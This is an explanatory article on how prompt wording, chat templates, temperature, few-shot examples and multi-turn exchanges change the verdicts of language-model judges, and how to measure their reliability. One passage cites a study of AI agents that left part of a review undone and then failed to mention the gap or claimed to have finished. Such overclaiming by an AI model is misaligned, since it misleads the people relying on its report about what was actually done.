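# How prompt format and multi-turn dialogue change language model outputs and their reliability as evaluators

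## How prompts, examples and conversations reach a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which word or word fragment is likely to come next, given the text so far, and adding one. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do many of the automatic graders that researchers and companies use to mark answers, review code and compare different models' outputs. A model can grade the same material differently when someone rewords the request, adds worked examples or spreads the exchange over several messages. This rarely matters in casual chat, but it can change the conclusion of a study whose results are those grades.

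### One token at a time

The fragments, called *tokens*, are short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. This is called *sampling*. The software adds the new token to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. The model's *context* is everything it can read at a given moment, and the *prompt* is all the text it receives before it writes its reply.

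A setting called *temperature* controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature T, the probability of a token with score s is proportional to exp(s/T). Suppose a grader is about to write either "correct", with a score of 2, or "incorrect", with a score of 1, and every other token has a negligible probability. At T = 1 it writes "correct" 73% of the time, and two runs on the same answer disagree about 39% of the time. At T = 0.5 it writes "correct" 88% of the time, and as T approaches 0 that share approaches 100%.

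Setting the temperature to 0 reduces variation in a model's grades but does not eliminate it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes commercial services whose replies still vary at that setting. Some recent models do not offer the setting. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reproduces the error message that appears when a request to a GPT-5 model includes a temperature, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Researchers therefore need to measure how often a grade changes when the wording stays the same before they can tell whether a new wording changed it.

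### A chat is one text with markers in it

A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, even though a chat window shows separate messages. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, describes the conversion in its guide *Chat templates*. It starts with a list of messages, each with a role. System messages give standing instructions on how the model should act, user messages come from the person or program making the request, and assistant messages hold the model's replies. A template joins the list into one text and marks where messages begin or end, usually with special tokens.

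The markers work because developers train a chat model on conversations in exactly this form. Models use different markers, even when they were trained from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while the template for Zephyr-7B, which has the same base model, puts a speaker label in front of every message. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers results in "drastically worse performance". The template usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's message. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

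The model therefore receives some text that no user typed. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* shows a short chat about buying shoes after the template has converted it. The converted text ends with the opening of the assistant's message, followed by an empty pair of reasoning markers. Testing software can also change the text, so two laboratories asking the same model the same question may send it different text. lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, a manual page for a program that runs benchmarks, describes an option that wraps each test question in the model's template. Turning it on also removes the space that the program otherwise puts before the answer.

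### The transcript is the memory

A *turn* is one message in a conversation, from the user or from the model. Models generally keep nothing between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer guide for Claude, describes the service as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the whole history with every request. OpenAI describes its text generation the same way. Both companies now offer to store the history so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still processes the earlier text. OpenAI bills all earlier input tokens in a stored chain of replies as input again.

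According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, each of the model's replies also becomes part of the input for the next turn. If a grader wrote "correct" in its first reply, that word is part of the text it uses to generate the second. The format does not require assistant messages to come from the model. Anthropic lets developers send assistant messages that Claude never produced, so an experimenter can insert an earlier grade, such as a wrong one, and see what the model writes next.

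Many current models write out their reasoning before the visible reply, and whether that reasoning stays in the context for later turns depends on the model. According to Anthropic, in June 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models kept it by default, while the Haiku models dropped it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, from the same month, describes reasoning tokens as discarded after each step, though a newer OpenAI guide describes an option that restores reasoning from earlier turns on models that support it. A grader asked to defend its verdict may therefore see the verdict but not the reasoning behind it.

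Long conversations can also reach the limit of the model's *context window*, which is a million tokens for the larger Claude models. Anthropic offers a feature that summarises earlier messages as the conversation nears this limit. After that, the model may receive a summary of the marking rules instead of the rules themselves.

### Four names for arrangements of the text

A *zero-shot* prompt states the task without worked examples, and a *few-shot* prompt includes some, with their answers. An exchange is *single-turn* if the model gets the whole task in one message and replies once. It is *multi-turn* if it runs over several messages and the model reads the earlier ones before each reply. Either kind of prompt can be used in either kind of exchange. For example, a conversation of twenty messages is zero-shot if none of them contains a worked example.

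A few-shot prompt can list its examples in a single message, followed by the new case. It can also present them as invented earlier turns, with each example in a user message, its grade in the assistant message that follows, and the new case in the last user message. *Keeping track of information*, a programming notebook from the University of Cambridge, points out that few-shot prompting and an ordinary conversation history share this alternating pattern. The examples can be worded identically in both layouts, but in the invented conversation the grades appear where the model's own past replies would, so the prompt looks like a multi-turn exchange even though the model replies only once.

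### Language models as judges

An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to grade, compare or classify outputs. Its *verdict* is the score, label or preference it returns, and a *rubric* is the written criteria and score levels it has to apply. The idea was already in circulation when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested it systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (June 2023) and described three forms. In *pairwise* judging, the model reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *pointwise* judging, it reads one answer and scores it, from 1 to 10 in the paper's prompt. *Reference-guided* grading gives the judge a solution to compare against and can be combined with either of the other two.

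Pairwise judging requires many more comparisons as systems are added, from 15 pairs for six systems to 190 for twenty. Pointwise judging avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues expected it to miss small differences between answers, and its scores to shift more when the judge model changes. Their evidence for giving the judge a reference solution came from ten mathematics questions, with the two answers to each shown in both orders. GPT-4, the strongest judge in their tests, accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt. The count fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had written separately. The sample is small, but one of their examples shows the kind of mistake GPT-4 made. It correctly calculated a shopping bill of $280 on its own, but when judging two answers, $115 and $295, it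 added 100, 90 and 90 and got 295.

MT-Bench, the test set they introduced, has 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with a human in 85% of the comparisons where both named a winner, while two humans agreed in 81%. The often-repeated figure of over 80% agreement with human preferences comes from this count, which leaves out ties. Agreement falls to 66%, against 63% between humans, when ties are included and GPT-4 is counted as choosing a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed its preference. Guessing would give 50% on the first count and 33% on the second. On both counts, GPT-4, which has since had several generations of successors, agreed with humans about as often as they agreed with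 each other. These votes were preferences between chat replies, so the results don't show how well GPT-4 can decide whether an answer is correct.

When Zheng and colleagues split a conversation over two judge prompts, GPT-4 had trouble finding the earlier reply that a follow-up question referred to, so they put both full conversations into one prompt and told the judge to focus on the second question. That judge reads a multi-turn conversation but gives its judgment in a single turn. A judge that gets its instructions in pieces, or has to answer an objection, is in a multi-turn exchange itself, and good results from single-turn judging are weak evidence that it will judge well in such an exchange.

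The use of judges has since spread well beyond MT-Bench. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes the Arena-Hard benchmark, in which GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of a baseline, another version of GPT-4. Developers also use judges in training. *FairJudge* (2026) names preference-based alignment, in which a model learns from preferences between outputs, as a standard use alongside evaluation. Reward models do a similar job pointwise. *JudgeBench* (2024) explains that they score each response separately, and the response with the higher score is preferred. If formatting affects the scores used in training, the model will learn to use the formatting that scores higher.

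Content moderation suits LLM judges because it consists of classifying text. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (October 2026), Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which both already have successors, rate the toxicity of 521 sentences. On a seven-point scale, the judges' average rating differed from that of human raters by 0.16 points, compared with 0.82 for Perspective and 1.03 for Detoxify, two popular toxicity classifiers. OpenAI lists security and code review among the uses for its models' highest reasoning setting, and researchers also have models score scientific papers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) mentions judges in health settings that apply criteria written by experts. However, Yang and colleagues (2026), cited by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, found that fewer than 8%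 of text-generation studies with an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

### One answer, four prompts

In their second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked judges whether proposed answers to difficult questions were correct. The prompts ranged from a minimal instruction to a long prompt with marking principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 worked examples.

A physics teacher sets this question: "You throw a ball straight up. Ignoring air resistance, what is its acceleration at the top of its flight?" A student writes: "9.8, because gravity still pulls it down even when it stops." Under the teacher's rubric, an answer is correct if it gives 9.8 or 10 and states or implies that the acceleration points downwards, even if the unit is missing. The student's answer is therefore correct, but a grader who has not seen the rubric could reasonably fail it for omitting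 "metres per second squared".

The basic version is a single message that contains the question and the student's answer and ends with "Is the student's answer correct? Reply with 'correct' or 'incorrect'." It is zero-shot, single-turn and pointwise. Adding the line "Reference answer: 9.8 m/s², downwards" would make it reference-guided but would not settle how to treat the unit.

The version with examples puts three graded answers before the same text. To "What is the weight of a 2 kg bag on Earth?" a student answered "20 newtons", graded "correct". To "A car moves at a steady 30 m/s in a straight line. What is the net force on it?" a student answered "Forwards, because it is moving", graded "incorrect". To "How many seconds does a stone take to fall 20 metres from rest?" a student answered "2", graded "correct". The prompt contains no rule about units, but the last answer is graded correct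 without a unit. The examples can go in the same message as the new case, or each can be written as an invented user message with its grade as the assistant's reply.

In the third version, the user splits the rubric across three messages. In the first, the user gives the question and the rule about the number, and asks the model to wait for more. The model agrees. In the second, the user adds the rule about direction, and the model acknowledges it. In the third, the user says that a missing unit does not matter, gives the student's answer and asks for the verdict. The model now has every rule it needs, but two of its own replies separate them.

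The disputed version begins like the bare one, and the model replies "correct". The user then writes, "I don't think that's right. The ball has stopped at the top, so its acceleration must be zero. Please look again." The model gives its second verdict with the question, the student's answer, the first verdict and the objection all in its context. The objection is a common mistake in school physics and gives no reason to change the grade. If the model had instead replied "incorrect" because of the missing unit, and the user had objected that the teacher does not require units, the model would have been right to change its verdict.

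## What it means for a model to be a reliable evaluator

When a grader changes its verdict on the ball question, the verdicts alone don't show whether it corrected a mistake or made one. "Reliable" can refer to at least five properties, and a grader can have some of them without the others.

| Property | What a researcher compares |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The judge's verdicts with the ground truth, such as an answer key |
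| Agreement with human raters | The judge's verdicts with those of people who graded the same items |
| Consistency | Verdicts from repeated runs on identical input |
| Direction of error | The number of wrong answers passed with the number of right answers failed |
| Stability | Verdicts before and after a change that should not matter, such as the order of two answers |

Reliability can also be divided in other ways. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (June 2026) treats disagreement between judge models as a separate layer, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026) also checks whether a judge's written critique supports its verdict.

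An evaluator's accuracy is the same as its agreement with human raters when human labels are the only possible ground truth, as with questions of taste. The two can differ when there is an answer key, because human raters make mistakes too.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can be high just because one label is common. Suppose the physics teacher and a judge grade the same 100 answers. They both pass 76 and both fail 6, so they agree on 82%. Of the other 18, the judge alone passes 14 and the teacher alone passes 4.

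The teacher passed 80 answers in total and the judge 90. If each had handed out that many passes at random, they would both have passed 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the answers and both failed 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so they would have agreed on 74% by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the observed agreement p_o exceeds the chance agreement p_e, as a share of the largest possible excess:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.31

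A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low value here reflects a real weakness, since the judge caught only 6 of the 20 answers that the teacher failed. If the judge and the teacher had each passed half the answers and still agreed on 82%, kappa would have been 0.64.

Kappa compares two raters, while *Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number and can count a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5. Alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled. In the example, D_o is 0.18. The two raters gave 170 passes and 30 fails between them, and two labels drawn at random from that pool differ 25.6% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.18/0.256 = 0.30. With two raters and unordered labels, kappa and alpha are usually close.

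Correlation is a weaker test than either. A judge that scores every answer one point too low correlates perfectly with the human raters but never agrees with them. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had three experts mark each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference. Pairs of experts reached an average kappa of 0.801, which is a realistic upper limit for a judge on that task. Of the 54 models tested as judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. Nine of those 36 failed a test based on kappa because they agreed with the experts clearly less than the experts agreed with each other.

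The largest recent comparison is *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026), which ran 21 judges at temperature 0 in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human preference 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511. All 21 judges showed a gap of 34 to 41 points between agreement and kappa, which Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because at their estimated chance level of one third, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77.

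The 85% figure leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, whereas kappa includes them. A kappa of 0.511 implies about 67% agreement with ties included, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues report for GPT-4. Roughly half of the gap between the two figures therefore comes from ties. That is still a good reason to distrust "85% agreement" reported on its own, though not quite the reason Norman and colleagues give.

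The study also used JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers with labels that record which answer is objectively correct, whereas MT-Bench's labels record preferences. Three generations of OpenAI models had almost the same kappa on MT-Bench, with 0.451 for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and 0.457 for GPT-5.4. On JudgeBench, their kappas were 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606, respectively. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 models on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench scores would therefore have been of very little use to a researcher choosing a model to judge correctness.

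### Consistent and wrong

Suppose 100 students answer the ball question, and 60 answers are correct under the teacher's rubric. Of those 60, 25 give the right number and direction but no unit. A judge that has not seen the rubric fails every answer without a unit and makes no other mistakes. It gives the same 100 verdicts in each of ten runs, so its alpha across runs is 1. But it judges only 75 answers correctly, and it reports a pass rate of 35% when the true rate is 60%. Running it again or taking a majority vote would not reveal the problem.

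Real judges can repeat their verdicts almost perfectly even when many of those verdicts depend on which answer comes first. Norman and colleagues measured test-retest reliability as alpha across three to five identical runs, with caching turned off so that the service could not return a stored reply. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.992 on MT-Bench, the highest of the 17 judges they tested this way. But when they swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.289.

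Even a judge that agrees closely with people can lead researchers to false conclusions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (September 2026) examined how often a judge's scores lead a researcher to report a difference between two equally good systems. For most agreement measures on rating scales, these false findings were most frequent when agreement was in the range usually labelled "almost perfect", and they returned to their normal rate only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because a consistent judge with a small bias produces little noise, so a statistical test detects the bias and the researcher mistakes it for a real difference.

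When two runs of a judge disagree about an answer, at least one of them is wrong, so the judge's error rate must be at least half the rate at which its runs disagree. Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that the judge is accurate, because both runs can be wrong.

### How much verdicts vary when nothing changes

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, September 2026) began with a pilot in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, at temperature 0, compared the same two answers to each of 50 Arena-Hard prompts ten times. The mean flip rate was 6.4%, and the ten verdicts were not unanimous for 20% of the prompts.

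Ayyagari's flip rate for an item is the share of pairs of runs that give different verdicts, counting a change to or from a tie. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If one run differs from the other nine, 9 of the 45 pairs differ, or 20%. If the runs split evenly between two verdicts, 25 pairs differ, or 56%. In the pilot, 40 items had a flip rate of zero and the other ten averaged 32.2%, so the average across all 50 was 6.4%. The same model won overall in all ten runs.

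In the full study, four judges compared the answers of ten models with a fixed baseline, again ten times each, on all 500 Arena-Hard prompts and the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, another pairwise benchmark. The judges also scored MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10. On MT-Bench, a flip between two models means that the lead passed from one to the other, a lead became a tie, or a tie became a lead.

| Judge (temperature 0) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
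|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

The judges differed mainly in the number of items on which their verdicts varied across runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave differing verdicts on 12.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons. For each judge, about 34% to 40% of run pairs disagreed on the items where its verdicts varied.

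MT-Bench's follow-up questions gave less stable results than its opening ones. For Gemini, the leader changed in 7.5% of comparisons on follow-up questions, compared with 5.4% on opening questions. The judges scored the follow-up answers without seeing the first turn. Ayyagari attributes the difference to this missing context, which is plausible, although the follow-up questions also differ in content.

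Most of this variation cancelled out in the rankings. Across Gemini's ten runs, no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it, and the top five were always the same models. Some closely matched models did change places, such as Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, which swapped order on AlpacaEval in four of the ten runs. Sonnet 4.5 was less stable, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

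The choice of prompts added more uncertainty to the rankings than the judges' inconsistency did. When Ayyagari resampled the prompts, he could not separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models with 95% confidence in the Arena-Hard ranking judged by Gemini. A perfectly consistent judge would have left the same number unresolved. The rankings also depended on which model was the judge. Ayyagari listed 15 expected orderings, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in every run with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every run of every judge.

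All four judges ran on one Google cloud platform, and Ayyagari did not turn off caching. Cached replies would lower the flip rates, possibly more for some judges than others, so caching could explain part of Haiku's steadiness. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with the smallest reasoning budget it accepts. Google and Anthropic have since released successors to Gemini 2.5 Pro and both Sonnet models.

Other studies found both more and less variation. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (October 2026), 21.2% of Arena-Hard outcomes changed on an identical rerun, while the overall result moved by 0.5 to 1.2 points. The experiment used one pair of models, chosen because their published head-to-head result was close to 50–50, so many of the individual comparisons were probably close. Changing the judge moved the overall result by up to four points.

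Claude Opus 4.8 was much more consistent in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026). It classified 774 cases in which an AI agent had left part of a review undone, based on whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it or claimed to have finished. Eight identical runs all agreed on 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. In most of the split cases, the runs disagreed about whether the agent had failed to mention the gap or had claimed full coverage.

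Repeating a judgment and taking the majority reduces this kind of noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which covers 29 tasks, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. The vote recovers the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

### Swapped answers and harder questions

Norman and colleagues measured test-retest reliability and position flips on both their main test sets. A position flip occurs when swapping the order of two answers changes the verdict.

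| Judge | Flips, MT-Bench | Flips, JudgeBench | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Test-retest, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 | 0.974 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 | 0.878 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 | 0.892 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 | 0.896 |
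| Mean of all 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% | 0.944 | 0.913 |

JudgeBench is harder than MT-Bench for most models, and 13 of the 17 judges flipped more often on it. The other four, listed first in the table, flipped less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also had the two highest kappas on JudgeBench, above 0.84. Strong judges probably flip less on JudgeBench because they can work out the correct answer, which gives them a firm basis for choosing. MT-Bench asks for a preference, and even a strong judge may find little to choose between two good replies. Weak judges are less consistent on JudgeBench because they often can't tell which answer is correct, and position can then decide the verdict.

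Norman and colleagues turned off or restricted built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so these figures may not apply to the same models with full reasoning. The three companies behind the best-known judges in the table have also since released stronger models.

A judge with a test-retest reliability of 0.95 changes some verdicts on an identical rerun, so some position flips would have occurred even if the order of the answers had stayed the same. For the steadiest judges, this run-to-run variation may account for much of a 2% or 4% flip rate.

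### How errors distort a pass rate

Two more measures describe the direction of a judge's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. A lenient judge has high sensitivity and lower specificity. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and one judge grades the answers twice, first with a lenient prompt and then with a strict one.

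| | Lenient prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Correct answers passed (of 600) | 570 | 528 |
| Incorrect answers passed (of 400) | 40 | 12 |
| Observed pass rate | 61% | 54% |
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 91.6% |

The two prompts differ by 1.4 points in accuracy but by 7 in pass rate. With the lenient prompt, 40 wrong passes roughly cancel 30 wrong failures. With the strict prompt, 12 wrong passes offset only a small part of 72 wrong failures. If one laboratory used the lenient prompt and another the strict one, two equally good models would appear to be 7 points apart. Small changes in wording can shift a real judge's leniency in this way.

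In general:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, November 2025) points out that the direction of the bias depends on how good the graded model is. The judge can mistakenly pass wrong answers, which are common from a weak model, or fail right answers, which are common from a strong one. The lenient prompt overstates accuracy when the true rate is below two thirds and understates it when the rate is higher. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time would score 86.5%.

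Both prompts also shrink the measured gap between models. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 is 0.85 for each prompt, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5.

When a judge's task is to find faults, a "positive" is a fault, so a judge with low sensitivity misses many faults and makes the system look better than it is. *Catching One in Five* (June 2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling customer transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure. A near-zero failure rate from such a judge is almost no evidence that failures are rare.

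### Correcting the pass rate

Anyone who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the last term and dividing by the bracket gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the lenient prompt this is (0.61 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.51 / 0.85 = 60%. For the strict prompt it is (0.54 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.88 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.51 / 0.85, which is also 60%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues proposed it for LLM judges.

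Researchers have to estimate the error rates from a *calibration set*, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 pairs with known labels. The study applied those rates to 65,704 pairs and listed as a limitation its assumption that the rates stay constant.

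That assumption can fail when the prompt changes. If a researcher corrects the lenient prompt's 61% with the strict prompt's error rates, the result is (0.61 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.85 = 68%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Correcting the strict prompt's 54% with the lenient prompt's error rates gives 52%, which is also further from the truth. A new prompt therefore needs its own calibration, although the researcher can reuse the same human labels if the judge regrades those answers with the new prompt.

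Using error rates from other data can fail in the same way. The formula allows the share of correct answers to differ between the calibration set and the test, but it requires the judge to be as likely to pass a correct answer in one as in the other, and likewise to fail an incorrect one. That won't hold if the wrong answers in the test are more persuasive than those in the calibration set, or if one model's style is easier for the judge to grade.

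*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) shows that correcting for a judge's errors can make a comparison between models less accurate. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as judge, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate than Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by this quantity, so a small value greatly magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

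Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the pass rate humans gave a sample of the model's answers and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, giving those verdicts less weight when the judge is poor. It put Gemma 15 points ahead, which is the right direction but about three times the true difference.

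A good judge can still save human labour. Suppose people grade 200 of the 1,000 answers in the example, 120 correct and 80 incorrect, to measure the lenient prompt's error rates. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected pass rate has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, compared with 6.8 for the pass rate among the 200 human-graded answers alone. But when Lee and colleagues tested seven real judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, the human votes alone would have given a more precise estimate in every case. With Claude Opus 4.6, the two estimates were close in precision.

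### Testing whether a format change alters verdicts

A researcher who changes a prompt's format should have the model grade the same answers with both versions, then compare the two grades for each answer. Differences in quality between answers are likely to affect grades far more than the format does, and comparing grades for the same answer removes those differences.

Suppose a judge grades 400 answers twice with the old format and once with the new one. 44 verdicts differ between the first old-format run and the new-format run: 24 change from pass to fail and 20 from fail to pass. *McNemar's test* uses only these 44 verdicts. If the format has no effect on the pass rate, each change is equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 20 would then occur about 65% of the time, so there is no evidence that the pass rate changed.

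The new format may still have altered individual verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. We can check this with the second old run. Suppose 20 verdicts differ between the two old runs, and 12 of those are among the 44 that changed with the new format. Then 32 verdicts changed only with the new format and 8 changed only on the plain rerun. If the format made no difference, the new run would be just another rerun, and these 40 verdicts would split about evenly. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 32 to 8 would then be about 0.0002. The new format changed 11% of verdicts, compared with 5% for a plain rerun, so it altered grades without making them higher or lower on average.

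*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (May 2026) uses a similar baseline. It runs the identical prompt three times at temperature 0, measures how often the verdicts disagree, and subtracts that rate from the flip rate after the change under study. It resamples whole items to get a confidence interval, because several verdicts on one item are not independent evidence. For example, ten runs on 50 prompts can measure behavior on those prompts well, but they don't count as 500 independent tests.

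Small studies can miss real effects. *Judging the Judges* (April 2026) used McNemar's test to compare judges' correctness on 400 items before and after a change of method, and estimated that it could reliably detect only improvements of about 4 to 5 percentage points or more. Testing many formats makes false positives more likely, because at the usual 5% threshold about one in twenty formats with no real effect will seem to have one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026) ran 18 McNemar tests and used the Holm correction, which sets stricter thresholds when there are several tests.

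That study also limited each test to items for which software could read both verdicts. This restriction is necessary, but it can hide an effect of the format itself, because one format may produce more unreadable replies than another and the test leaves those items out. In Ayyagari's second pilot, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies contained no readable verdict until Ayyagari made the service return the verdict in a fixed field. A researcher should therefore report the number of missing verdicts for each format.

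## Wording, rating scale and answer format

Researchers first measured how prompt format affects models that answer questions, rather than models that grade answers. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone moved accuracy by as much as 76 points on some benchmarks, and one by Mizrahi and colleagues in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the ranking of models. Benchmark developers responded by giving every model the same template, but according to *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), it was unclear which models a given template helped or hurt.

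### How much of the effect comes from reading the answers

Benchmark scores also depend on how software marks a model's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two common methods. In *exact matching*, the software searches the model's reply for a fixed string, such as "The answer is:" followed by a letter. In *log-likelihood scoring*, the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, without having it write a reply.

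Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with either of two templates. The string the software searches for appears in 78 of the correct replies with one template but only 55 with the other. The benchmark reports 78% and 55%, although the model was right equally often. Log-likelihood scoring can also mislead if a template makes the model likely to open with a word such as "The". Every answer letter then has a low probability, and the most likely letter may not be the answer the model would have written.

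*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored. The study tested seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Log-likelihood scoring and rigid answer matching often missed correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. Scores varied less across templates when an LLM judge marked the answers instead.

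This is a good argument about models that answer questions, but it doesn't show that judges are insensitive to format. A judge usually has to reply with one of a few fixed labels, so the software can't have mistaken a synonym for a change from "correct" to "incorrect". In a study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, rated 250 summaries from 1 to 5, and the software could read every score. All the scores stayed the same when the researchers repeated the prompt, but a third changed when they reworded it. Replacing exact matching with a judge therefore makes the benchmark depend on the judge's sensitivity to wording.

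### Three prompts, four scales and ten models

Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied several features of a judge's prompt and tested every combination. For their rating tasks, people recruited online scored 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7. Each sentence received 10 sentiment ratings or 15 toxicity ratings. Ten models then rated the same sentences with three prompts and four scales, for a total of 120 configurations per task.

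The shortest prompt stated only the task and the scale. The middle one gave fuller instructions and three examples. The longest also described every score level, listed scoring principles, set out a procedure and gave more examples. The scales were 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 in decimals, and 0 to 100. The researchers converted all scores to the 1–7 range before comparing them.

On average, a configuration's mean rating differed from the human mean by 0.11 points, and only 7% of configurations were off by more than 0.3. Errors on individual sentences were larger, at 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity, because ratings that are too high and too low cancel out only in the average. The judges were therefore better suited to estimating how toxic a model's output is overall than to deciding whether to block a particular sentence.

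Changing the scale alone could shift the average toxicity rating by 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the full range. Most of this problem came from the −3 to 3 scale:

| Only this changed | Average shift in toxicity | Largest shift | Average without −3 to 3 | Largest without −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Prompt detail | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Model | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

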